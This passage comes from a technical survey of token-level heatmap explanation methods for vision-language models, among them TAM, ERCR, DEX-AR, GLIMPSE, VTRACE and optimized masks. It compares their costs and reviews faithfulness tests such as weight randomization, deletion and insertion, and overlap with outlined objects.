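ERCR then subtracts a context map computed with the same formula as TAM, but it chooses the weights differently. For each earlier position, it compares the model's 50 most likely words there with the 50 most likely at the position being explained. The more the two rankings differ, the more weight the earlier word's map receives. Liang and colleagues reason that earlier words with more different rankings are less likely to share evidence with the word being explained.

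This is nearly the opposite of TAM's rule, which gives the most weight to words closely related to the target. Both papers report cleaner maps after subtraction. Perhaps almost any average of other words' maps captures patterns common to all of them, such as patches that are bright for every word. Subtracting those patterns could then improve the maps even if particular words don't interfere with the target.

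Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the context map can contain useful evidence when two words share a region. They also distinguish the readout from the log-probability of the generated word, and test whether the highlighted regions affect that log-probability. ERCR is still a readout of the visual tokens, so averaging over grids does not bring it closer to a gradient of the answer.

### Choosing between the methods

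On LLaVA-1.5, Bousselham and colleagues measured running times of 0.66 seconds per image for their version of Grad-CAM, 0.71 for DEX-AR and 6.20 for Chefer's method. Chefer's method might run faster if the program carried a single row of R down from the top layer instead of multiplying full matrices, since the heatmap uses only that row. On Qwen2-VL-2B, Liang and colleagues measured 1.61 seconds per caption for TAM and 1.93 for ERCR. These figures cannot be compared with those for LLaVA-1.5 because the models and tasks differ.

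| Method | What it differentiates or reads out | Cost per token | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on visual tokens | The word's logit, with respect to visual tokens before the final layer's output | One backward pass to the chosen layer | Deep tokens no longer match their patches |
| Chefer and colleagues | The word's logit, with respect to attention weights in all layers | One backward pass through all layers, plus matrix products | Hides negative evidence, and values are not shares of the logit |
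| ALBEF's cross-attention maps | An image-text matching score, with respect to one layer's cross-attention | One backward pass for all words of a text | Explains the match, not why a model wrote a word |
| DEX-AR | A provisional logit at each layer, with respect to that layer's attention | One short backward step per layer | Can mark barely used patches and misses information passed on by words |
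| TAM | Final visual tokens, scored with the word's output weights | No backward pass | Uses states that cannot affect the answer, and subtraction can erase shared regions |
| ERCR | The same readout, averaged over three image sizes | No backward pass, but two extra forward passes per image | Shares TAM's weaknesses |

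## Combining token maps for a whole answer

Suppose someone asks what color the fruit on a market stall is, and the model answers "The fruit is yellow." Each token has its own heatmap, but a person checking the answer usually wants one map for the whole sentence. The simplest method, averaging the token maps, works badly. Grammar and the question largely determine "The", "fruit" and "is", so the image hardly affects them, but if the software rescales each map before averaging, even these tokens get a bright spot. If only one token in a twelve-token answer depends on the image, eleven twelfths of the average would come from the other tokens.

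Using the summed log-probability as the target, as for whole captions, helps somewhat because it gives predictable tokens little weight. But a token can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the fruit. The model may give "The" and "It" similar probabilities, and the map would then show whatever in the picture affects the choice between them.

### Comparing the answer with and without the image

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, select the tokens that depend on the image before they compute a map. They run the model on the real image and on a heavily blurred copy, with the same question and the same finished answer. Each run gives the log-probability of every token after its fixed prefix. The difference is the token's log-likelihood ratio:

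ratioₜ = log P(tokenₜ | prefix, question, image) − log P(tokenₜ | prefix, question, blurred image)

They keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The target score is the sum of the kept tokens' log-probabilities.

Suppose "yellow" has a log-probability of −0.1 with the image and −3.1 without it. The log-ratio is 3.0, so the image makes the word about 20 times as likely, and the rule keeps it. If "is" has a log-probability of −0.05 with the image and −0.06 without it, the log-ratio is 0.01 and the rule drops it. The log-ratios of all the tokens add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer, so they also show how much of the image's total effect falls on each token.

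The rule works on pieces of words, which is useful for names. In one of the researchers' examples, LLaVA-1.5 attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci. Blurring the painting barely changes the probabilities of "ardo" and "inci", because the start of the name already makes them predictable.

The rule always excludes the first token of the answer. Xing and colleagues observe that its probability often drops sharply without the image, since it tends to determine the structure of the rest of the sentence. But in "Yes, there is a dog", the first token is the answer, and the rest follows largely from the question. If the answer is a single token, the rule leaves no tokens to explain. For yes/no questions, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is a better target.

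Blurring can also hide a word's real dependence on the image. It removes detail but leaves broad patches of color, so "yellow" may remain likely and have a small ratio. Xing and colleagues found that a blurred baseline generally gave better maps than a blank image or random noise, but a gray image is also worth trying for a question about color.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, object to comparing only the full image with no image. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.6 without the image, 0.9 when only the relevant region is visible, and 0.6 again with the full image, because another region lowers it. Its ratio is zero, although it depends on both regions. Their method, EAGLE, reveals regions one at a time and adds up how far the word's probability lies above its lowest value during the process. The word in the example then scores above zero,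 but the sum starts only after the first region is visible. A word that becomes certain when that region appears and stays certain therefore scores zero, as if it came from language alone.

Token selection improved the maps only modestly. When Xing and colleagues compared it with using the probability of the whole sentence on LLaVA-1.5, selection did better on four of six deletion and insertion scores and slightly worse on the other two. A keyword tagger that never uses the image came close on one of the three benchmarks. These results make sense if tokens that don't depend on the image contribute little to the gradient. The ratios may be more useful as a list printed beside the map, showing which words the image affected.

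### Optimizing a mask

Once the answer has a single target score, one backward pass is enough for a Grad-CAM map. Xing and colleagues prefer to search for a mask, adapting a method that Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020) introduced in *iGOS++*. The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each location. A value of 1 keeps the original pixels and a value of 0 replaces them with blurred ones:

masked image = M × image + (1 − M) × blurred image

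If f is the target score, the search looks for the mask that minimizes

f(image masked with M) − f(image masked with 1 − M) + penalties

The first term is low when blurring the chosen region removes the answer, and the second lowers the total when that region alone is enough to restore the answer.

Suppose f is −0.1 for the real image and −3.1 for the blurred one. Blurring only the fruit gives −2.9, and blurring everything except the fruit gives −0.2. A mask that blurs the fruit therefore scores −2.9 + 0.2 = −2.7. A mask that blurs the whole picture scores −3.1 + 0.1 = −3.0, which is lower, so without penalties the map would cover everything. If the penalty is 2 for the whole picture and 0.4 for the fruit, which fills a fifth of the picture, the totals are −1.0 and −2.3, so the fruit mask has the lower total and is chosen. The size of the bright area therefore depends partly on the penalty.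 Another penalty favors smooth masks.

The search measures how the score changes when whole regions are removed, so it can find evidence that a single backward pass misses because the score has leveled off. It still uses gradients to improve the mask step by step. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) uses integrated gradients for these steps because an ordinary gradient can lead the search to a poor local solution.

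The original iGOS++ optimizes separate masks for removing and restoring evidence. Xing and colleagues use one mask for both, which cut the average time per sample from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds and made most scores slightly worse. They also add a penalty that fades during the search, to make the early steps more stable.

The mask applies to the picture itself, so the method also works on models that have several image encoders or cut the picture into crops, where no single grid of visual tokens covers everything. For models that use crops, the researchers had to rewrite the cropping code so that gradients could pass through it.

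The search gets little signal when the image barely changes the score. Xing and colleagues therefore tested only on questions where every model's answer clearly depended on the image, which left 34% to 47% of the questions in three benchmarks. People often most want to explain wrong answers, but XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a page in a software toolkit for explaining AI models, warns that the method also works poorly when the model's confidence is very low or its prediction is wrong.

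### GLIMPSE: weighting layers and tokens

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, computes a map for every token and combines them afterwards.

1. Backpropagate from the token's logit to all attention matrices. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient and set negative products to zero, as Chefer and colleagues do.
2. In each layer, average the heads, giving more weight to those whose attention is concentrated where the gradient is positive.
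3. Give each layer a weight that combines the size of its gradients with a factor that grows with depth. Accumulate relevance from the first layer to the last, using these weights.
4. Read off how relevant each image patch and each word of the prompt is to the generated token.
5. Multiply the token's probability p by its average relevance to the prompt, a. Scale these products to add up to one over the answer, and use them to weight the token maps.

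The weight of token t is

βₜ = pₜaₜ / Σₖ pₖaₖ

For example, if "yellow" has a probability of 0.9 and a prompt relevance of 0.4, and "is" has 0.95 and 0.1, the products are 0.36 and 0.095, so "yellow" counts almost four times as much.

The depth factor matters most. Each layer's factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times the previous layer's. Shen tested GLIMPSE on a 64-layer version of Qwen2.5-VL, so the last layer's factor is roughly 300,000 times the first layer's, and the last 12 layers account for 91% of the total. Large gradients in early layers can only partly offset this, so GLIMPSE's maps come mostly from the last layers even though the method uses all of them.

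Shen measured the rank correlation between the maps and human attention maps, which record the regions people needed to see to answer a question. The correlation was 0.250 for the full method but −0.167 without the depth factor, meaning that the maps tended to rank regions in the opposite order to people. With the depth factor but only the last 20 layers, it was 0.237. Chefer's method also had a negative correlation when it used all layers (−0.153), but using only the last 12 raised it to 0.171. Changing other parts of GLIMPSE lowered the correlation less, to 0.234 with equal head weights, 0.203 without the link to the prompt and 0.185 without the model's confidence.

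Shen attributes the negative values to noise from early layers. This explanation is reasonable, particularly since Chefer's way of accumulating relevance counts some of the early layers' influence more than once. But Shen chose the settings whose maps agreed best with people, which is a measure of plausibility. The ablation did not test whether maps without the depth factor are also less faithful to the model. The early layers may contain real influences that people would not point to.

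Weighting tokens by confidence is also debatable. It reverses the effect of using log-probabilities, which give less weight to nearly certain words. In Shen's example, a model lists the food in several dishes and wrongly includes noodles. The model gave "noodles" a low probability, so the word has little weight in the final map. That makes the map look better, but someone investigating the mistake would want to see the map for "noodles".

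### DEX-AR: visual against textual sensitivity

DEX-AR weights tokens by the same rule it uses for attention heads, with gradients it has already computed. For each generated token, Bousselham and colleagues take the largest visual gradient across all heads and layers and subtract the largest text gradient. If the text gradient is larger, the weight is zero and the token's map adds nothing. The method rescales each token map before adding it, so only these weights determine how much each token counts. In one example, a model writes "suitcase" as two tokens. The map for "suit" highlights a pile of suitcases, while "case" gets a weight of almost zero because the model can predict it from "suit".

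To test the weights, the researchers built sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car" and marked which tokens name objects. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of the explanation on the marked tokens rose from 45% to 93% with the token weights, and to 95% when they also used DEX-AR's head weights. The fixed template makes this an easy test, since the model can predict "well" after "as" without the picture. The researchers may also have mislabeled some tokens. They treated the first "as" as filler, but whether the sentence continues with "as" or stops after "I see a bus" depends on whether the picture contains anything else.

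Comparing the two maxima shows whether some visual token had a larger gradient than every text token, not whether the image mattered. For example, "yellow" may depend heavily on both the fruit in the picture and the word "color" in the question, but it gets a weight of zero if the gradient for "color" is slightly larger. This could happen more often in long answers, because each new token adds another text gradient that might exceed the visual ones.

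### Where the rules disagree

Suppose the question is "What is on the stall?" and the model answers "The stall has bananas, a scale and a cat." The image shows bananas, but no scale or cat. The model gives "scale" a high probability because texts about market stalls often mention scales, and it mistakes a crumpled bag for a cat. The table uses invented numbers, with a threshold of 1 for the log-likelihood ratio.

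| Word | Probability with image / blurred | Log-likelihood ratio | GLIMPSE: probability × link to prompt | DEX-AR: visual − text gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stall | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.01, dropped | 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.39 | 0.2 − 0.9, weight 0 |
| bananas | 0.90 / 0.045 | 3.0, kept | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 1.5 − 0.8, weight 0.7 |
| scale | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0, dropped | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.5 − 1.2, weight 0 |
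| cat | 0.40 / 0.02 | 3.0, kept | 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 1.3 − 0.6, weight 0.7 |

GLIMPSE gives the invented "scale" as much weight as "bananas", because the model assigned the word a high probability and it is relevant to the question. The other two rules drop it. All three keep "cat", but GLIMPSE gives it the least weight, even though the map for "cat" is the one that could show that the bag caused the mistake.

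GLIMPSE does not rescale the token maps before combining them, so a token's contribution depends on the strength of its map as well as its weight. If "scale" hardly depends on the image, its map is faint and adds little despite its weight. DEX-AR has no such safeguard, so a token that wrongly receives a large weight contributes a full-strength map.

Dropping "scale" from the combined map is reasonable, because no region of the picture explains it. But the map then marks the bananas and the bag, and a reader could easily take it as visual support for the whole sentence. Anyone who publishes such a map should also list the words it leaves out.

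### Long answers and written reasoning

The methods differ widely in cost. The timings below come from different models and computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Work for one answer | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on selected tokens | Two forward passes to select tokens, then one forward and one backward pass | – |
| GLIMPSE | One backward pass per token | – |
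| DEX-AR | One short backward step per layer for each token | 0.71 seconds |
| Optimized mask | Many forward and backward passes on altered images | 7.4 seconds (Xing and colleagues), 31–63 seconds (Chen and colleagues) |
| EAGLE | A search that tests about 2,000 combinations of 64 regions | 177–804 seconds |

Memory can be as big an obstacle as time. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the optimized mask needed up to 97 GB, while EAGLE, which uses no gradients, needed at most about 18 GB.

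GLIMPSE runs one backward pass per token, which takes little compute for a short answer. But a model that writes out its reasoning may produce 2,000 tokens, and if each pass took a fifth of a second, GLIMPSE would need almost seven minutes. It cannot merge the passes because it discards negative values separately for each token. Xing and colleagues' rule first adds the chosen log-probabilities into one number, so it needs only one backward pass for an answer of any length.

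Written reasoning also changes which tokens depend on the image. Suppose the model writes "the fruit at the front looks yellow" and later "Final answer: yellow". The earlier sentence is part of the fixed prefix, so the last word is nearly certain even with a blurred image. Its log-likelihood ratio is close to zero, and someone who tested only the final answer would conclude that the image did not matter. The test has to include the reasoning, where the first "yellow" should have a high ratio.

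In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that much of the evidence for an answer can pass through intermediate words. In one example, an officer's cap supports the answer mainly through words such as "wearing" and "badge". A method that counted only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest route through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to 2nd.

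Their method, VTRACE, runs the model forward once over the finished text. From the attention weights and value vectors, it estimates how much each token contributed directly to every later token, and stores these estimates in a matrix W. After rescaling W, it adds up the routes of every length:

total = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the cap contributes 0.02 to the answer directly, 0.4 to "wearing" and 0.5 to "badge", and these words contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to the answer, respectively. The cap's total contribution is 0.02 + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.24, twelve times its direct contribution.

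VTRACE also estimates how much the whole response depends on the image. It masks the image, then the question, then both, and records how far the response's log-probability falls each time. Suppose the drops are 30, 20 and 40. Masking the image lowers the log-probability by 30 on its own and by a further 20 (40 − 20) when the question is already masked, so the image's share is the average, 25. The same calculation gives the question a share of 15. The method then scales the image scores so that their total matches this 25:15 ratio, without changing the order of the patches.

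VTRACE took about 0.26 seconds to trace every generated token and 0.24 seconds to trace a single part of the response. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, while a relevance propagation method that needs a backward pass for each token used 87 GB.

VTRACE is fast, but it does not differentiate a chosen score, so it cannot show which regions favored "yellow" over "green". It also averages W over the layers, so it counts some routes that cannot occur. If "badge" takes in information about the cap only in a late layer, and the answer draws on "badge" only in an early one, that information cannot reach the answer through "badge", but VTRACE would still count the route.

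## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

Two methods often produce different heatmaps for the same answer, and looking at them does not show which is closer to what the model did. Three tests can help. Computing a map for a different word takes one more backward pass, randomizing the weights takes a spare copy of the model, and deleting parts of the image takes dozens of forward passes. It makes sense to run them in that order, because a map that fails one test does not need the more demanding ones after it.

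### Changing the target word

One test compares heatmaps for two words in the same answer about the same image. For example, if a model answers "The stall has bananas and a scale" and the photograph contains both, we can compute one map for "bananas" and another for "scale". If the maps are the same, they mark whatever stands out in the picture and cannot explain either word. Raw attention weights always fail a version of this test that compares candidate words at one position, because all the candidates share the same weights.

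A test that compares the heatmaps for two words should use words that refer to different parts of the picture. "Yellow" and "green" both depend on the bananas, so the maps for their logits may correctly be bright in the same place. Measuring the similarity over many images, for example with a rank correlation, is also better than judging it by eye. Some similarity is normal because both maps come from the same activations.

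TAM passes Li and colleagues' placebo test because replacing each TAM map with the map for an earlier word cut the average overlap with the named object from 27.4% to 6.2%.

Passing this test shows only that a method doesn't ignore its target. The map for a very improbable word can look quite different from the others, even though the model would never write that word.

### Randomizing the weights

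If a heatmap explains what a model learned, destroying what the model learned should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heatmaps for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. They also randomized single layers, leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

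Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in these tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were random, and their heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixels. But randomizing the weights scrambled the signs of the map's values, and its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once, which a person looking at the picture would have missed.

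Grad-CAM's result is less clear than its reputation suggests. Adebayo and colleagues also used a structural similarity index, which measures how well local patterns of brightness match, to compare the maps. On this measure, the Grad-CAM maps from their Inception network stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse. Another is that when only the layers above the chosen one are randomized, Grad-CAM still adds up the same feature maps, but with different weights. If many of these feature maps are active on the main object, the object may stay bright.

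Later work disputes what the test measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures that combine two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. This makes sense, since a photograph with one central object gives even a random network little else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how one draws the random weights, although every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomization. Judging by its title, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also disputes the order of randomization.

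*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. That is probably the best way to use it, provided the test pictures contain more than one object. Passing the test proves much less than failing it. For example, a TAM map would change if someone randomized the output weights, even though the visual states it is computed from cannot affect the answer.

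The test also works for outputs other than class scores, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to object detectors. A randomized multimodal language model would write nonsense, so one has to supply the original answer and compute the map for "bananas" at the same position in the same text. The main comparisons of methods for multimodal models do not include this test, so anyone using one of those methods should run it.

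### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and checks whether the answer becomes less likely.

1. Run the model on the full image, and record its answer and the answer's log-probability.
2. Replace the whole image with a blank and score the same answer again.
3. Remove the top 10% of the image according to the heatmap, then 20%, and so on. Score the same answer each time, without letting the model write a new one.
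4. Rescale the scores so that the blank image counts as 0 and the full image as 1.
5. Plot the rescaled scores against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A deletion test removes image regions in order of their importance on the heatmap, and an insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the regions in the same order. With a good heatmap, the model's score falls early during deletion and recovers early during insertion, so the area under the score curve is low for deletion and high for insertion.

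The rescaling in step 4 is

normalized score = (score − blank score) / (full score − blank score)

Suppose the answer has a log-probability of −2 with the full image, −10 with a blank one and −6 after a deletion. The normalized score is (−6 + 10)/(−2 + 10) = 0.5, so the deletion removed half of what the image contributed to the log-probability. If the deletion covered half the image, and the score fell in straight lines from 1 to 0.5 to 0, the area under the curve would be 0.5. If deletions guided by another map lowered the score to 0.1 at the same point, the area would be 0.3.

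Normalized scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the log-probability drops to −11, the score is −0.125, because the partly deleted image made the answer less likely than the blank image did. The scores also become unreliable when the image hardly matters. If the log-probability is −2 with the full image and −2.1 with the blank one, a drop of 0.1 moves the normalized score from 1 to 0. Xing and colleagues avoided this by testing only questions that clearly depend on the image, but scores from such a test describe the answers that rely most on the image rather than a model's typical answers.

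Deletion and insertion tests can legitimately disagree. Suppose a picture shows two bunches of bananas, and either one is enough for the model to answer "yellow". A heatmap that marks only one bunch scores well on insertion, because restoring that bunch brings the answer back, but badly on deletion, because the other bunch is still there.

### The choice of blank

There is no neutral way to remove part of a picture. Blurring hides printed text well but leaves a banana yellow. Gray removes the color, but a gray patch with the outline of a banana still reveals its shape. Noise destroys both color and outline but adds a texture that real photographs rarely have.

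The choice of blank can matter more than the choice of method. Xing and colleagues tried three blanks for their optimized mask on LLaVA-1.5, using questions from MMVP, a benchmark built from images that a widely used image encoder confuses.

| Blank | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 0.366 | 0.811 |
| All pixels zero | 0.407 | 0.644 |
| Random noise | 0.381 | 0.696 |

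The blur did best, but if the test used the same blank as the mask search, the differences may come from the test rather than the quality of the maps. Areas therefore can't be compared across papers that use different blanks.

A more basic objection is that a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Liang and colleagues plot scores for the full range of deletions and insertions, but they limit this problem by basing their main comparison on small ones, of 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels. Another remedy is to delete regions of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture. If covering the crates lowers the score for "yellow" as much as covering the bananas does, the region the map highlights is not specific to that answer.

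A random map and a map that is brightest in the center are useful baselines for the same reason. The main comparisons discussed below include neither, so it is hard to tell how good their weaker scores are.

### When a method optimizes its own test

Xing and colleagues found that their optimized mask did far better than Grad-CAM when they tested LLaVA-1.5 on the MMVP questions. The table also shows their results for LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model that divides images into crops.

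| Method | LLaVA-1.5: deletion | LLaVA-1.5: insertion | LLaVA-OneVision: deletion | LLaVA-OneVision: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| Chefer's method | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| Optimized mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

The optimized mask has a large advantage because the search for it optimizes almost the same two quantities that the test measures. Grad-CAM uses one backward pass and does not adjust its map to the test.

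The result still shows that the answers depended on some regions much more sharply than the Grad-CAM maps indicated. One could check whether the mask is also a better explanation in general by searching for it with a blur and testing it with gray, or by testing it with moved or recolored objects.

The other methods rank differently on the two models. Iterated integrated attributions, a method that adds up gradients along paths through the network's layers, had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM on LLaVA-1.5 but a much worse one on LLaVA-OneVision. A good score on one model is therefore weak evidence for using the method on another.

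### Human maps as a competitor

Shen tested GLIMPSE on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, using questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps, so the human maps could be scored in the deletion and insertion tests like another method. Shen measured the area under each test's curve over the first 5%, 15% and 30% of image patches.

| Map | Deletion / insertion at 5% | Deletion / insertion at 15% | Deletion / insertion at 30% |
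|---|---|---|---|
| Human attention | 0.852 / 0.149 | 0.707 / 0.344 | 0.589 / 0.502 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 / 0.134 | 0.718 / 0.276 | 0.617 / 0.424 |
| Chefer's method, last 12 layers | 0.937 / −0.005 | 0.802 / 0.170 | 0.719 / 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 / 0.027 | 0.872 / 0.124 | 0.782 / 0.251 |

The human maps beat every automatic method at all six levels, although the margin over GLIMPSE at 5% deletion is only 0.003. Each human map averages at least three people's maps for a question and uses no information from the model, so it would be the same for any other model.

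The simplest explanation is that the model mostly depends on the same regions people need, and that the automatic maps mark these regions less precisely. The human maps would then be fairly faithful on average, but they would fail where the model relies on something unexpected, which is where an explanation would be most useful. An average over many ordinary questions gives little weight to such cases, so it helps to report the scores for wrong answers separately.

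### Perplexity and its zero point

Bousselham and colleagues score a fixed text by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. They divide the perplexity after deletion by the perplexity with the full image. If the total log-probability of a four-token answer falls from −2 to −6, the ratio is e^(4/4), or about 2.7. A fall of 20 would give a ratio of about 148, so a few answers can dominate the average.

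The test replaces up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average color and computes the area under the ratio. If the deletion changes nothing, the ratio stays at 1 and the area is 0.9, which is the baseline for the scores. On ImageNet pictures, deleting the pixels that DEX-AR ranked highest gave LLaVA-1.5 an area of 2.31, compared with 1.43 for Grad-CAM. But on questions from VQAv2, the dataset that Goyal and colleagues balanced to weaken language priors, the areas were 0.93 and 0.91, so deleting the pixels that either method ranked highest hardly affected the perplexity of the correct answer.

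The researchers also delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should do little harm. For BakLLaVA, a model similar to LLaVA, integrated gradients had the second-best area on ImageNet, 13.50, when the highest-ranked pixels went first. The area was 12.77 when the lowest-ranked pixels went first, so its ranking made almost no difference. The corresponding areas for DEX-AR were 18.10 and 2.48.

The appendix defines the ratio as above, but the formula in the main text exponentiates each perplexity again, which exaggerates large changes. The measure also scores the correct answer rather than the one the model gave, so explaining a mistake requires holding the mistaken answer fixed instead.

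In the paper's test on sentences with labeled filler words, filtering raised DEX-AR's signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12. This ratio compares the explanation's share on object words with its share on filler. But the average squared difference between the maps and the object outlines fell only from 0.13 to 0.12. The filter is therefore good at choosing words, but the result does not show that it makes the map for each word more faithful.

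### A comparison from 2026

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Their own method, designed to be fast enough for use in training, adds up each visual token's direct contribution to a word's logit. These are the normalized scores, in percent, for 1,000 images from COCO Caption.

| Method | Deletion at 5%, 15%, 30% | Insertion at 5%, 15%, 30% |
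|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.19, 82.44, 78.34 | −0.10, 2.47, 28.02 |
| Attention rollout | 84.75, 71.57, 58.48 | −0.11, 0.03, 38.43 |
| AttnLRP | 76.42, 64.22, 52.92 | −0.06, 12.10, 45.67 |
| TAM | 83.91, 79.33, 73.29 | 0.02, 23.54, 45.24 |
| Gong and colleagues | 70.96, 59.45, 50.34 | 0.06, 14.39, 45.22 |

The new method is best at deletion, TAM is best at insertion at 15%, and AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, is narrowly best at insertion at 30%. These mixed results fit Gong and colleagues' remark that their maps may not be the most faithful, because the maps leave out indirect contributions.

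The first insertion column is close to zero for every method. Restoring 5% of the pixels to a blank canvas apparently gives the model nothing it can use, however well they are chosen. On a second dataset, OpenPSG, all seven methods scored below zero at this level, between −2.71 and −11.77. These results support the objection that heavily masked images are too unlike real ones.

The name "Grad-CAM" can also refer to different calculations in different papers on multimodal models. In this comparison, the Grad-CAM scores are identical to those of class activation mapping in every column, so they probably come from a readout of the visual tokens, as in the TAM paper, rather than a gradient of the generated word. Shen computed gradients with respect to the final layer, while Bousselham and colleagues used their variant without averaging.

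### The case against perturbing images

Li and colleagues reject deletion tests for generated text, arguing that masking part of the image changes what the model writes. The word under study may disappear or its context may shift, leaving no fixed output whose confidence can be compared. They also consider the amount of computation unacceptable, because each token has its own map and would need its own series of masked images.

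Holding the answer fixed removes the first problem. To test ERCR, their refinement of TAM, Liang and colleagues keep the earlier words, mask the image, and compute the log-probability of the same next word. On Qwen2-VL-2B and COCO Caption, deleting the 30% of pixels that TAM ranked highest lowered the log-probability of object words by 2.18, making them about 9 times less likely. With ERCR's ranking, the log-probability fell by 2.40, making them about 11 times less likely. The test takes substantial compute, but a sample of words is enough to compare methods.

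Keeping the answer fixed means the test misses the image's influence on a word through the earlier words, such as its influence on "phone" through "talking on a cell". Letting the model write a new caption captures this influence, but mixes it with the effects of every other change in the text. Keeping the earlier words fixed is the right choice for testing the map of a single word, because the map also leaves out that influence.

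### Scoring overlap with objects

Li and colleagues instead measure how well the maps match objects people have outlined. They call this plausibility and do not present it as faithfulness. They score the match with intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

- **Obj-IoU** compares the bright part of an object word's map with the object's outline. An automatic threshold decides which cells count as bright. If 80 cells are bright, the object covers 100 and they share 45, the score is 45/135, or 33%.
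- **Func-IoU** applies to words such as "the" and "and", whose maps should be dark. It is the share of the image below a threshold taken from the nouns in the same caption.
- **F1-IoU** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b).

F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of Func-IoU and Obj-IoU, which prevents a nearly empty map from scoring well. On COCO Caption with Qwen2-VL-2B, attention rollout scored 96.5% on Func-IoU but only 5.7% on Obj-IoU, so its F1-IoU was 10.8%.

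The table shows results for the same model, including those that Liang and colleagues added for ERCR.

| Method | COCO Caption: Obj-IoU | COCO Caption: Func-IoU | COCO Caption: F1-IoU | GranDf: F1-IoU | OpenPSG: F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 | 28.01 | 32.41 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 | 30.83 | 40.95 |
| ERCR | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 | 37.20 | 44.64 |

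More than half of ERCR's gain over TAM on COCO Caption comes from function words. TAM's Obj-IoU with ERCR's Func-IoU would give a combined score of 42.1. That part of the gain is questionable because Li and colleagues count pronouns as function words. The choice between "his" and "her" can depend heavily on the picture, so a map for "her" that is bright on a woman may be correct, but it lowers the score.

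Image processing can also raise the scores. Adding a smoothing filter to TAM raised its Obj-IoU from 22.4% to 27.4%, although the filter uses no additional information from the model. Bousselham and colleagues report overlap scores of 36.3% for DEX-AR and 28.9% for Grad-CAM on LLaVA-1.5 with Pascal VOC, another dataset of outlined objects. They choose the threshold that gives each map its highest score, so these figures cannot be compared with those in the table.

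The main problem with overlap is that an unfaithful map can score higher than a faithful one. If the model wrote "bananas" because of the crates, a faithful map has zero overlap with the bananas, while an unfaithful map that marks the bananas gets a high score. If the model mentions an object that is not in the image, there is no outline to compare with the map, so Obj-IoU leaves the word out. The measure therefore works best when the object is in the image and the model relied on it to choose the word.

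Rankings by overlap and by deletion can differ sharply. Attention rollout has far lower overlap than TAM on COCO Caption, but when Gong and colleagues tested both on a slightly newer Qwen model, it did much better than TAM at 30% deletion. Shen notes that the optimized masks of Xing and colleagues had excellent deletion and insertion scores but a rank correlation of −0.20 with human attention maps. Shen suspects that the search favors scattered pixels over whole regions. That may be right, and deleting whole objects instead of ranked pixels would be a good way to check.

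Overlap is a reasonable measure when the goal is to locate objects with a model. Deletion and insertion are more relevant to explaining an answer, despite their flaws, because they at least rerun the model.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The map is blank | The gradient comes from the final layer's visual tokens, or no cell is positive | Use an earlier layer and look at the values before ReLU |
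| Different words have the same map | The method ignores the target, or the words share a region | Try words for separate objects, or use the difference between two logits |
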